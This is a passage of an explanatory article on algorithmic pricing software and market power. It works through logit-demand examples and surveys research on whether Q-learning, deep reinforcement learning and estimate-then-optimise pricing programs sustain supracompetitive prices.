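# Algorithmic pricing agents and market power

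## Prices, surplus and what counts as collusion

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices, or to recommend them to the people who do. Airlines have done this for decades, and hotels, petrol stations, landlords and online shops have followed. Canada's Competition Bureau, in *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), counted more than 60 companies offering such services in Canada. Economists and competition authorities worry that sellers who used to compete may end up charging more than competition would allow, and that whoever runs the software may take a larger share of the gains that buyers and small sellers used to keep.

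The simplest pricing programs follow fixed rules that a person wrote, such as always charging 2 percent less than a named rival. Estimate-then-optimise systems fit a model of demand to past prices and sales, then compute the price with the highest predicted profit. Trial-and-error learners start without any model of the market, try different prices and gradually favour the profitable ones. Among these, researchers have mostly studied Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price in each situation. The newest kind is the LLM pricing agent, a large language model that is given a goal in words and a table of recent prices and profits, and outputs a price.

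### Two sellers and their buyers

A small simulated market is enough to introduce the economics. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used it to test learning software. It is still a standard test bed, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) puts both Q-learning and language models into a market of the same form.

Two sellers each offer one product. A unit costs 1 to supply, and both products have quality 2. Buyers' tastes differ, so a seller who charges a little more than its rival loses some customers but not all of them. Each buyer takes one product or buys nothing. Economists call this pattern of choice logit demand, and it gives seller 1 the following share of all potential buyers:

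q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [1 + exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures differentiation, the spread of buyers' tastes. Buyers switch more readily when it is smaller. A seller's profit in one round is its margin times its share, which for seller 1 is (p₁ − 1)·q₁.

The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, given the other's. Setting the slope of a seller's profit to zero gives

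p − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − q),

and the only price that satisfies this for both sellers at once is 1.473. Each then serves 47 percent of potential buyers and earns 0.223. The price stays well above cost even though the sellers compete, because each has some customers who prefer its product.

The monopoly price maximises the two profits added together. The condition changes in one place:

p − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − 2q).

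A seller setting its price alone loses every customer who leaves, including those who go to the rival. Two sellers setting prices together lose only the customers who stop buying altogether, so their most profitable price is higher, at 1.925, where each earns 0.338. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that this price is finite because buyers can choose to buy nothing.

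Consumer surplus is what buyers are willing to pay minus what they actually pay. When both sellers charge p, it is 0.25·ln(1 + 2·exp((2 − p)/0.25)) per potential buyer. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price cuts it from 0.715 to 0.327. Of the 0.388 that buyers lose, the two sellers together gain 0.229, and the remaining 0.159 goes to no one.

At the monopoly price, 73 percent of potential buyers still buy, down from 94 percent. Each of them pays 0.452 more, which transfers 0.330 to the sellers. The 21 percent who stop buying lose 0.058 of surplus, and the sellers lose the 0.101 of profit they used to earn from them. These two losses add up to the missing 0.159.

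| Per potential buyer, per round | Both charge 1.473 | Both charge 1.925 | One charges 1.473, the other 1.925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each seller | 0.223 | 0.338 | 0.368 and 0.118 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.715 | 0.327 | 0.590 |
| Total surplus | 1.161 | 1.002 | 1.076 |
| Share of buyers who buy | 94% | 73% | 91% |

### One round and many

The last column of the table shows why high prices are hard to sustain. When both sellers charge 1.925, either can cut its price to 1.473 and raise its profit from 0.338 to 0.368, leaving the rival with 0.118. If the rival has already cut its price, a seller earns 0.223 by doing the same, instead of 0.118. In this prisoner's dilemma, each seller cuts its price whatever it expects the other to do, and both earn 0.223 instead of 0.338.

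Unlike sellers who meet only once, sellers who meet repeatedly can discourage undercutting by making tomorrow's price depend on today's. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes a simple reward-punishment scheme in which each seller starts at a high price, stays there as long as everyone else has, and drops permanently to the competitive price once anyone has cut. The threat is credible because once all sellers charge the competitive price, none can gain by changing its price alone.

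Whether the threat is strong enough depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller who holds the monopoly price forever collects 0.3375/(1 − δ). A seller who cuts collects 0.3679 once and 0.2229 in every later round, worth 0.3679 + δ·0.2229/(1 − δ) in all. Holding is at least as good when

δ ≥ (0.3679 − 0.3375) / (0.3679 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.21.

Calvano and colleagues gave their programs a discount factor of 0.95. At that value, holding the price is worth 6.75 and cutting it is worth 4.60, so holding is much more profitable.

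The threshold of 0.21 assumes that 1.473 and 1.925 are the only prices on offer. A seller free to choose any price can keep more margin by cutting only to about 1.66, which earns 0.412. The threshold is then 0.39 by the same calculation, and Calvano and colleagues put it at about 40 percent. More sellers raise the threshold further. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a version of this market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. An undercutting seller in that market takes customers from three rivals instead of one, and the threshold rises to about 0.56.

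A brief punishment can be enough to sustain the high price. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examines every strategy in the two-price game that depends only on the previous round. In one of the equilibria it identifies, both sellers charge the low price for one round after a price cut, then return to the high price. Once the sellers have stopped experimenting, this equilibrium requires a discount factor above 0.265, only slightly higher than permanent punishment requires.

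But the same enumeration also produced an equilibrium in which both sellers charge the competitive price in every round, and this one exists at every discount factor. Repetition makes high prices possible but does not guarantee them. Two sellers, or two programs, would still have to arrive at the same high price and compatible punishments, and the arithmetic doesn't show how they could do so without talking.

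### The profit gain

Researchers usually sum up an experiment in one number, the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ measures profit on a scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level, so it can mislead if read as a measure of prices or harm to buyers. If both sellers settle at a price of 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, Δ is 0.71 because profit rises steeply at first and flattens out near the monopoly price. Buyers lose 0.206, which is 53 percent of what they would lose at the monopoly price.

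Prices can also rise so high that they reduce the sellers' profits. If both sellers charge 2.40, each earns only 0.201 and Δ falls to about −0.19, although buyers are worse off than under monopoly pricing. When all four sellers in Lee's study used a small OpenAI model, prices drifted above the monopoly level and the sellers captured none of the monopoly gain. Lee therefore reports a price index alongside Δ.

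Den Boer and colleagues have two deeper objections. The first is that a high Δ is not evidence of collusion. Two sellers who charge the monopoly price every round, whatever the other does, would score a Δ of 1, even though neither would ever punish a price cut and either could lose heavily to a rival that made one. The second is that a high Δ does not show that the sellers gained from using their software. Calvano and colleagues computed Δ after their programs had settled, which took at least about 400,000 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1 percent to the present value of its profit. Both objections seem right, but Δ can still be used for what matters most to buyers, which is measuring whether the sellers' profits after learning exceed competitive profits.

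### High prices, tacit collusion and agreement

A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, whatever its cause. The cause need not be strategic. Harrington gives the example of a price floor that firms have lobbied the government to impose. Crude pricing software can also produce supracompetitive prices. If two sellers' programs each charge a fixed multiple of the other's price, prices keep rising whenever the product of the two multiples is greater than one. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, think this is how a second-hand book on Amazon came to be priced at millions of dollars, which is too high to be profitable.

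Tacit collusion is narrower and means high prices that sellers sustain without an agreement, because each expects a price cut to bring punishment. Harrington defines collusion by the link between what one seller charges today and what its rivals charge tomorrow, and treats the high price as the result. Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition, arguing that sellers would soon discard a program that charges too much by mistake, since a lower price would earn them more. Under a reward-punishment scheme, however, a price cut loses money, so a cleverer program has no reason to make one.

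Usage in the field is looser than this. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), for instance, applies the term "algorithmic collusion" to supracompetitive prices of any origin, though it acknowledges recent work that insists on distinguishing the two. Two papers can therefore report opposite findings about "collusion" even when they agree on what happened.

Neither a high price nor tacit collusion amounts to an illegal agreement. Harrington imagines the managers of two competing online bookshops. Each buys a learning program without knowing that the other has done so, and neither understands how the program works. Profits dip for a while, but then prices rise and stay high, and both managers are pleased and keep the software. Buyers pay what a cartel might have charged them, but no one has agreed to anything, and Harrington concludes that current US law does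 not forbid this. Elsewhere in the G7, parallel pricing without any agreement or contact between competitors is also generally lawful, according to the OECD's survey *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025).

In 2015, US authorities pursued sellers of posters on Amazon who had agreed on prices and then written code to make their pricing software carry out the agreement. The OECD explains that competition authorities treat such a case like any other price-fixing, with the algorithm as a tool.

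Programs that follow rules, or that estimate demand and optimise, will not punish a rival unless a programmer has written the punishment in. Calvano and colleagues observed in 2019 that the code itself may then be evidence of intent. A program that learns by trial and error might work out both the high price and the punishment without such instructions, so investigators would find no such evidence in its code.

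### Who ends up with the surplus

So far the question has been whether sellers avoid competing. Who captures the surplus is a separate question, and the two can have quite different answers. Competition authorities also treat them separately. The OECD, for example, discusses collusion under one heading and single-firm conduct, including personalised pricing, under another.

Suppose one company owned both products in the example market and knew exactly what each buyer would pay. It would charge each buyer that amount, sell to everyone who valued a product above its cost, and collect a surplus of 1.176 per potential buyer. That is all the surplus this market can produce, slightly more than the 1.161 at the competitive price. Buyers would keep none of it, whereas the monopoly price leaves them 0.327. They would be worse off than under the monopoly price even though no rival had punished another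 and every sale worth making had taken place.

Economists call this surplus extraction, and the Competition Bureau calls the extreme form by its textbook name, first-degree price discrimination. Sellers seem to be a long way from that extreme. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) found that online sellers often adjust prices to market conditions but that few appeared to personalise them, although more customer data was making personalisation easier. It drew on authorities' surveys of fairly small samples of firms.

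A platform between buyers and sellers can also raise its take rate, the share of each payment it keeps, or steer buyers by choosing which sellers they see first or at all. Small sellers may then bear the loss, even while they compete with each other as hard as ever.

Sellers that keep prices high do not always share the gain equally. When Lee placed different language models in the same market, the model with the highest opening and final prices earned less than the others, which priced a few cents below it. Learning software also sometimes leaves buyers better off. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulated Q-learning sellers on a shopping platform. When buyers had no search costs, the sellers captured roughly 80 percent of the available profit gain. When search costs were high enough, prices settled below the competitive level, and consumer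 surplus was higher than under full competition.

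## How trial-and-error learners come to punish price cuts

In a reward-punishment scheme, sellers' prices must depend on what their rivals charged before. Q-learning can produce such a scheme because it keeps separate estimates for each situation, or state. In the version that Calvano and colleagues tested, the state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round. Each seller picks from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. This gives 225 possible states, so a table with a row for each state and a column for each price has 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, written Q(s, p), of the discounted profit a seller will earn if it charges p in state s and then charges the price with the highest estimate in every later round.

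### How the table changes

After each round the program revises a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, p) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit it has just earned, δ is the discount factor, and max Q(s′, p′) is the highest value in the row for the new state s′. The part in square brackets is a fresh estimate of what the price was worth. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to that estimate.

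A market with only two prices, 1.473 and 1.925, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Let α be 0.15 and δ be 0.95, and suppose both sellers charged 1.925 last round. In seller 1's row for that state, the low price has a value of 6.80 and the high price 6.60, so seller 1 cuts its price and earns 0.368. In the new state, seller 1 has just charged 1.473 and its rival 1.925. The rival has usually answered such cuts by charging 1.473 itself, which has kept the values in this row down, and the best of them is 6.20. The fresh estimate is then 0.368 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.258, and the cell falls to

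0.85 × 6.80 + 0.15 × 6.258 = 6.72.

The low price still looks better than the high one. If the other cells stay as they are, two more price cuts lower the low price's value to 6.65 and then 6.59. That is below the high price's 6.60, so seller 1 keeps its price high from then on.

The table doesn't represent the rival or its punishment. The rival's reaction appears only as low values in the row that follows a price cut, and bad weather that reduced profits after every cut would have lowered those values in the same way.

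A program that always chose the highest value in the row would never test most of its options. So with probability ε it picks a price at random from the list instead. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink over time as e^(−βt), where t counts the rounds so far. In the setting they examined most closely, β is 0.000004, so the program still chooses at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 rounds, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million.

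Under certain conditions, a single Q-learner in an unchanging market will learn the best possible pricing rule. This is not guaranteed with two Q-learners, because each one's experiments and revisions keep changing the market the other is learning about. Researchers therefore have to run the programs to find out what they learn.

### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. They counted a session as settled once neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions settled, taking between 400,000 and several million rounds. The average at the midpoint of the parameter grid was 850,000 rounds. Once sessions had settled, the profit gain Δ was between 70 and 90 percent across the grid.

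In the closely examined setting, both sellers ended up charging the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. In another 37 percent their prices were constant but different, and in the rest prices moved in cycles, most of them two rounds long.

High profits alone would not have shown that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had found that Q-learners restricted their output, and so raised prices, even without the memory needed to punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether their programs would compete when punishment was impossible or unimportant. Without memory, the programs earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, so that future losses hardly mattered, Δ dropped to 16 percent. A Δ of about 12 percent can arise just because the competitive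 price is not on the list, if both sellers use the nearest price above it. At still lower discount factors Δ rose a little again, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to disturbed learning, because a lower discount factor also makes the table change faster.

The researchers then took pairs of sellers whose prices had settled and forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13 percent in the next round, to roughly 1.54. The seller that had made the forced cut also charged a low price in that round, although its rival's price had still been high in the round before. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and from a starting price of 1.78 it cost the seller 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit.

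The sellers' response fits punishment better than a simple drift back to normal, because after a small forced cut, both sellers went below the cut price before they recovered. Prices stayed above the competitive level, so the punishment was milder than it could have been, and it always ended. Calvano and colleagues think permanent punishment could not survive the learning phase, because a random experiment would eventually have triggered it and trapped both sellers at low prices.

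They also calculated directly whether each program was doing as well as it could against the other. In about half the sessions, both were, at least in the states they reached. Where a program fell short, the average loss was only 0.2 percent of profit. In states the pair never reached, their pricing rules were rarely optimal.

### More sellers and less stable markets

Δ fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. It fell partly because the table grew to around 50,000 cells with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stayed the same. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore, Δ recovered to about 75 percent. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common between two sellers, rare among three and almost absent among four or more, although later experiments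 have found it in larger groups.

Differences between the sellers mattered less than economists usually expect. When one seller's unit cost was half the other's, Δ was still 76 percent, and the less efficient seller's profit rose proportionally more. Random swings in demand lowered Δ to between 70 and 80 percent, depending on their size. Δ fell furthest, to below 60 percent, when a competitor entered and left the market at random. Punishments were then mild, and a fair number of price cuts were profitable.

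A trained program does not immediately do as well in a new market. Calvano and colleagues took programs that had settled, gave them new partners and switched off exploration. Δ fell at once from 85 to about 20 percent, then rose to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the time that the original learning had taken. The programs had mostly learned how to deal with one particular rival. This matters because firms would presumably train their software in simulation before using it on customers.

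### Sellers that take turns

Competing shops rarely change their prices at the same instant. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, let two Q-learners take turns setting prices, so that each price stays in place for two rounds. The products are identical, all buyers go to the cheaper seller, and supplying a unit costs nothing. Each seller sees its rival's current price before it moves, so its state can consist of that price alone. With seven possible prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth, each seller's Q-table has only 49 cells.

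The update rule needs one change. A price now earns a profit in the round when the seller sets it and another after the rival has replied, so the fresh estimate becomes

profit now + δ · profit after the rival's reply + δ² · max Q(s′, p′).

After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached what Klein counts as a collusive equilibrium, in which profits are above the competitive benchmark and neither seller could do better against the other's strategy. In 241 of these, the sellers charged the joint-profit-maximising price of 0.5. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in those 241 runs, the sellers undercut each other for a few rounds, and then the price jumped back to 0.5. The seller forced to cut earned less profit than it would have without the cut.

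The result depended heavily on how many prices the sellers could choose from. With 25 prices, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Instead, the sellers undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply and the undercutting began again. Economists call this pattern, which is familiar from petrol stations, an Edgeworth price cycle. The same seller always made the costly jump, while the other waited for it and earned more. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the seller that kept jumping could have earned more by acting differently. Buyers paid too much in both versions, but only the version with few prices fits the definition of tacit collusion.

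When costs change, a seller that sees a rival's price fall cannot tell whether the rival is undercutting it or just has lower costs. Calvano and colleagues left this problem for later work. Ballestero studied it in a master's thesis at the Universidad de San Andrés, using Q-learners that move in turn and have randomly varying costs. The learners still earned supracompetitive profits, but as uncertainty grew, price wars became the only remaining pricing pattern and collusive outcomes became harder to reach.

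### A market small enough to check by hand

With 15 prices, there are far too many possible strategies to list, so nobody can directly identify the collusive ones. Den Boer and colleagues therefore reduced the market to the two prices used in the worked example above. A strategy then specifies a price for each of four states, which leaves 16 strategies and 256 pairs of them. With a discount factor of 0.95, three of the 16 strategies form an equilibrium when both sellers use the same one.

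| Prices in the last round | All Defect | Grim Trigger | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | low | high | high |
| Own high, rival's low | low | low | low |
| Own low, rival's high | low | low | low |
| Both low | low | low | high |

All Defect is plain competition, and Grim Trigger is the permanent punishment that Harrington describes. Under Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, a seller also responds to a cut with a low price, but returns to the high price once both sellers have charged the low one at the same time.

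Once exploration has stopped, two sellers that both follow Win-Stay-Lose-Shift hold the monopoly price, which is worth 6.75 to each. A seller that cuts its price once earns 0.3679 in that round, 0.2229 in the punishment round that follows, and 0.3375 in each round after that. These earnings are worth 6.67, so cutting is slightly less profitable than holding the price.

Exploration can wipe out that margin. A rival that chooses at random part of the time sometimes fails to punish a cut and sometimes fails to reward restraint. With the profits of this market filled in, den Boer and colleagues' condition for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift to be an equilibrium is

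δ > (0.0608 + 0.0745ε) / [(1 − ε)(0.2292 − 0.3645ε)].

For Win-Stay-Lose-Shift to be an equilibrium, the discount factor must be at least 0.27 without exploration, 0.61 if each seller explores 20 percent of the time, and 0.95 at 29 percent. At a discount factor of 0.95, Grim Trigger remains an equilibrium up to about 52 percent exploration. In the simulations, the exploration rate ε shrinks as e^(−0.0001t), so it falls below the Grim Trigger limit at round 6,633 and the Win-Stay-Lose-Shift limit at round 12,308. Before round 6,633, All Defect is the only equilibrium. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a 2024 result in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude at all.

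Even after round 12,308, the programs need luck. By then most of them charge the low price in every state, so they reach the state in which both prices are high only if both try the high price at random in the same round. The chance is about 2 percent at round 12,308 and less than 0.01 percent at round 40,000. Both programs must also come to rate the high price above the low one in that state at about the same time. If only one does, it earns 0.118 against its rival's low price, and its estimate for the high price falls again.

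In 1,000 simulations, 41 percent of pairs ended with both sellers playing Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, 2.4 percent with Grim Trigger and 3.6 percent with All Defect. About 53 percent ended in no equilibrium. Yet both sellers were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, which means many high prices occurred without a collusive equilibrium. When exploration faded ten times faster, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift became possible at round 1,231, but only 16 percent of pairs reached it or Grim Trigger. With much slower exploration, the share never rose above about 55 percent.

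Den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learners do not "systematically" learn to collude. By "systematically" they mean with probability one, which is a demanding standard. If 41 percent of pairs build a working punishment scheme without being instructed to, Q-learners clearly can learn to collude. Their definition of equilibrium is also stricter than the one behind Calvano and colleagues' figure of about half, since it requires the best possible price in every state, including states the sellers never reach. They dispute the evidence for calling most outcomes with 15 prices collusive, but they do not claim that most of these outcomes are spurious.

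The main criticism is that forcing a price cut can suggest that both sellers punish undercutting when only one does. Suppose seller 1 charges the low price only after it has undercut seller 2, and seller 2 charges the low price only after seller 1 has undercut it. If a researcher forces seller 1 to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. Seller 1 loses money, and the result looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But seller 1 never punishes seller 2, which could earn 0.368 instead of 0.338 by undercutting in every round.

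This objection is fair if forced cuts are the only evidence, but it is weaker against the whole experiment, because Calvano and colleagues also calculated how much each program could gain by switching to its best strategy. Seller 2 could gain 9 percent in this example, while the average gain in their experiment was at most 1.2 percent in each of the 10,000 settings, so profitable undercutting of this kind can't have been common.

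### Slow, synchronised and easy to beat

The time scale is a more serious problem. At a discount factor of 0.95, only about the first 165 rounds matter to a seller, and Den Boer and colleagues calculate that each program chooses its price at random in more than 164 of them on average. Its profit in those rounds therefore depends on which prices are on the list. Choosing at random from the original 15 prices gives an average price of 1.70 and a profit of 0.280, well above the competitive profit of 0.223. A list that starts just above cost and is centred on the competitive price would give a profit of 0.172. On this view, any gain that matters to the firm comes from the researchers' choice of list.

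A discount factor of 0.95 per round is very low if a round is an hour or a day, though, and a realistic firm would be far more patient. Greater patience makes later profits count more, but as the discount factor approaches one, the values in the table have to rise much further from where they start, and the share of collusive equilibria in the two-price market falls to zero. Patience also doesn't shorten the wait, and 850,000 rounds at one price an hour take 97 years.

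Calvano and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their programs learn slowly, but pointed out that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle. They also suggested that firms could do some of the training in simulation. Den Boer and colleagues doubt this, because a seller has to learn what its customers will pay and can only learn that from them.

The programs also have more in common than independent competitors would. They start at the same moment with the same learning rate, exploration schedule and list of prices. Computing the list and the starting values takes knowledge of demand that the sellers supposedly lack. In the *Management Science* version of their critique, den Boer and colleagues argue that this much synchronisation suggests the sellers would need an explicit cartel agreement.

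Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) lets each of two firms choose how much its own Q-learner explores. In every equilibrium of that choice, both firms earn more than the competitive profit, so the result does not depend on imposing identical exploration settings. But both firms still use Q-learning, and they care only about their average profit in the very long run, so the analysis does not account for how long learning takes.

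Unequal learning rates seem to matter more. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) gave one Q-learner a learning rate of 0.5 and its rival a rate of 0.01. The faster learner charged less and earned considerably more. Each firm would then want the faster program, and the firm with the slower one would have good reason to change its settings.

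A firm could also choose a different kind of program. Den Boer and colleagues tried Exp3, a simple method that raises the probability of choosing prices that have earned well. They measured the discounted profit gain from the first round, using a discount factor of 0.9999, which corresponds to an interest rate of 3.7 percent a year if prices change daily.

| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
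|---|---|---|
| Seller uses Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Seller uses Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The choice of software is another prisoner's dilemma: a seller earns more with Exp3 whatever its rival uses, but both would earn more if both kept Q-learning. However, the Q-learner loses to Exp3 largely because it is still experimenting, so these results are weaker evidence about trained Q-learners. With the exploration schedule used here, it still chooses at random about 71 percent of the time after some 84,500 rounds, when later profits no longer matter at this discount factor.

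Den Boer and colleagues nevertheless expect that colluding software can be built. They think it would need one part that seeks a collusive price, another that competes, and a mechanism that switches between them according to how the rival behaves. Den Boer has helped design programs along these lines. A programmer would have to build in that structure deliberately, whereas the worry about Q-learning was that it might learn to collude without being designed to.

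### Faster learners

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* notes that there is little evidence that real sellers use Q-learning much. Calvano and colleagues chose it because it is simple and has few settings, and they expected newer methods to learn faster. One way to speed up learning is to calculate, after every round, what each of the other prices would have earned, but Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that this tends to lead to competitive prices. Another way to speed up learning is deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network that can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices.

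In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) applied a method of this type called soft actor-critic to the same two-seller market. One network, the critic, estimates the value of any price in any situation. A second network, the actor, turns those estimates into a range of prices from which the program draws. The actor can keep that range wide where the critic's estimates are still uncertain and narrow it where one price is clearly best, so less of the experimenting is wasted. Prices no longer have to come from a list. The programs maximise average profit per round without discounting, because any discount factor that works numerically would be absurdly low for short intervals. Even 0.99 per two-hour round would make a profit a year away practically worthless.

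After 50,000 rounds, or about six years at one price an hour, Frick forced one seller at a time to make the single-round price cut that looked most profitable. In 36 percent of these tests, the cut did not raise that seller's profit. Frick's summary reports this figure as a share of simulations, but the detailed results count tests, and each simulation had two, one per seller. High prices are stable only if neither seller can gain by cutting, so the share of simulations that meet this condition is at most 36 percent and may well be lower.

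By itself, the 36 percent is also weak evidence about collusion. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41 percent of the forced cuts were already unprofitable. Later, some pairs deterred cuts even while charging high prices. In the cases that passed the test, the rival punished for one round and prices then rose gradually, much as they had with Q-learning. When a cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent or less, which a firm might never notice.

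The sellers gained much less than with Q-learning. Δ averaged about 30 percent and ranged from 10 to 60. Frick puts the gain from random pricing over the same range at 40 percent, and den Boer and colleagues' figures for the 15-price list imply nearly 50. On average, then, these programs earned less for their owners than random pricing would have, although some pairs may still have colluded. With three sellers, Δ averaged about 25 percent. With four, punishments took around 100,000 rounds to appear.

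Frick has shortened the wait from about a century to several years, but only in a market where costs and demand stay fixed. Several of den Boer and colleagues' other objections still apply. Both sellers run the same program and start it at the same time, and the range of permitted prices is still set using the competitive and monopoly prices.

Other deep-learning methods have mostly priced competitively. Deng and colleagues ran three kinds of program 20 times each in the same market. Q-learning with a table reached a Δ of about 0.6. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, reached about 0.1. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probability of each price directly and in small steps, stayed close to zero. The deep-learning programs also quickly outperformed Q-learners that had finished training, so the weakness that den Boer and colleagues found persists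 after Q-learners stop experimenting.

Frick also tried PPO and got a very different result, with a Δ above 80 percent after only about 5,000 rounds. But the programs had not learned to punish their rivals; they charged high prices whatever the rival did. Knowing which algorithm a program uses is evidently not enough to predict how it will price. Deng and colleagues restricted PPO to 15 fixed prices, while Frick's programs could choose any price within the range, but neither study establishes whether this explains the difference in results.

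Both studies mainly pair each program with a copy of itself. When Deng and colleagues paired a deep Q-network with PPO, prices above the competitive level were less likely than when both sellers used the same method.

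## High prices that come from learning errors

A pricing program that wrongly estimates how customers respond to price can keep its price high without threatening anyone. The easiest way to make this error is to leave a rival out of the estimate.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2·(own price) + (rival's price) units per round. If the rival charges p, a seller earns the most by charging (10 + p)/4. Both sellers do this only when each charges 3.33, so 3.33 is the competitive price, and each earns 22.2 per round. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 5, and each then earns 25 per round.

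Neither seller knows the demand formula. Each fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, ignores the rival's price, and charges the most profitable price on that line. If the two have always raised and lowered their prices together, each has lost only one unit of sales when prices rose by 1, because its own increase lost it two units and the rival's increase gained it one. Both therefore estimate demand as 10 − price and charge 5. If their price changes have been independent, each finds the true slope of −2, and its estimated intercept includes the effect of the rival's average price. Each then charges the best reply to that average, and repeated refitting brings both prices back to 3.33.

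Intermediate cases follow from the same reasoning. Let r be the amount by which the rival's price has typically risen when a seller raised its own by 1. The estimated slope is then −2 + r, and if both sellers settle at the same price, that price is

p = 10 / (3 − r).

An r of 0.5 gives a price of 4. If the sellers' prices have tended to move in opposite directions, r is negative and buyers pay less than the competitive price. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) work through the two extreme cases in general form in the online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion*.

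The prices that sellers reach also depend on what they already know. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, studied two sellers who price in this way. If both know the true slope and estimate only the intercept, prices converge to the competitive level. If they know the intercept and estimate the slope, prices converge to the joint-profit level. In the example, a seller that is sure the intercept is 10 and sells 10 − p units at price p concludes that the slope is −1 and charges 5. If the sellers know neither the slope nor the intercept, prices can settle at many levels, depending on where they started.

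### Experiments that move together

Two firms that never communicate might still run correlated experiments, for example by both testing higher prices on Friday evenings. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers that keep experimenting and find that positively correlated experiments can lead to prices above the competitive level, while prices return to that level when experiments are uncorrelated.

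The software can also create the correlation itself. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), Hansen and colleagues gave two sellers a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound). It scores each price by

average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current round and n is the number of times the seller has tried the price. The seller always charges the price with the highest score, so it returns to a neglected price once the second term has grown large enough. Nothing in the method is random except the breaking of ties.

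Hansen and colleagues prove that when two sellers choose between two prices and demand has no random variation, the share of rounds at the low price shrinks to zero. After each seller has tried both prices once, their records are identical, so they make the same choice in every round from the third on. Each seller is then comparing the profit when both charge the high price with the profit when both charge the low one.

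Random demand weakens the link because it gives the sellers different records. Hansen and colleagues simulated this with 91 possible prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a joint-profit-maximizing price of 0.80. They ran the simulation 500 times, for two million rounds each. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table compares the effect of price on profit with the random variation in profit.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.1 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
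|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median price | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Runs with the two prices within one cent | 3% | 25% | 54% | 69% |
| Profit as a share of the best attainable against the rival's prices | 95% | 89% | 83% | 81% |

When the sellers instead chose a random price 1 percent of the time and the price with the best average profit the rest of the time, prices stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

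Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in Amazon prices from 2014 and 2015 for 830 products. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the top two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This is weak evidence for their mechanism because they could not observe costs, demand or the sellers' software, and they do not claim that the mechanism explains the pattern.

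### Independent experiments can still go wrong

Sellers that experiment independently can still end up with correlated prices, because they react at the same time to what they have learned. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study any number of identical sellers facing linear demand with random shocks. Each seller first draws test prices independently. The sellers then stop experimenting, and in every round each refits a line to its own history and charges the price that would be most profitable according to that line.

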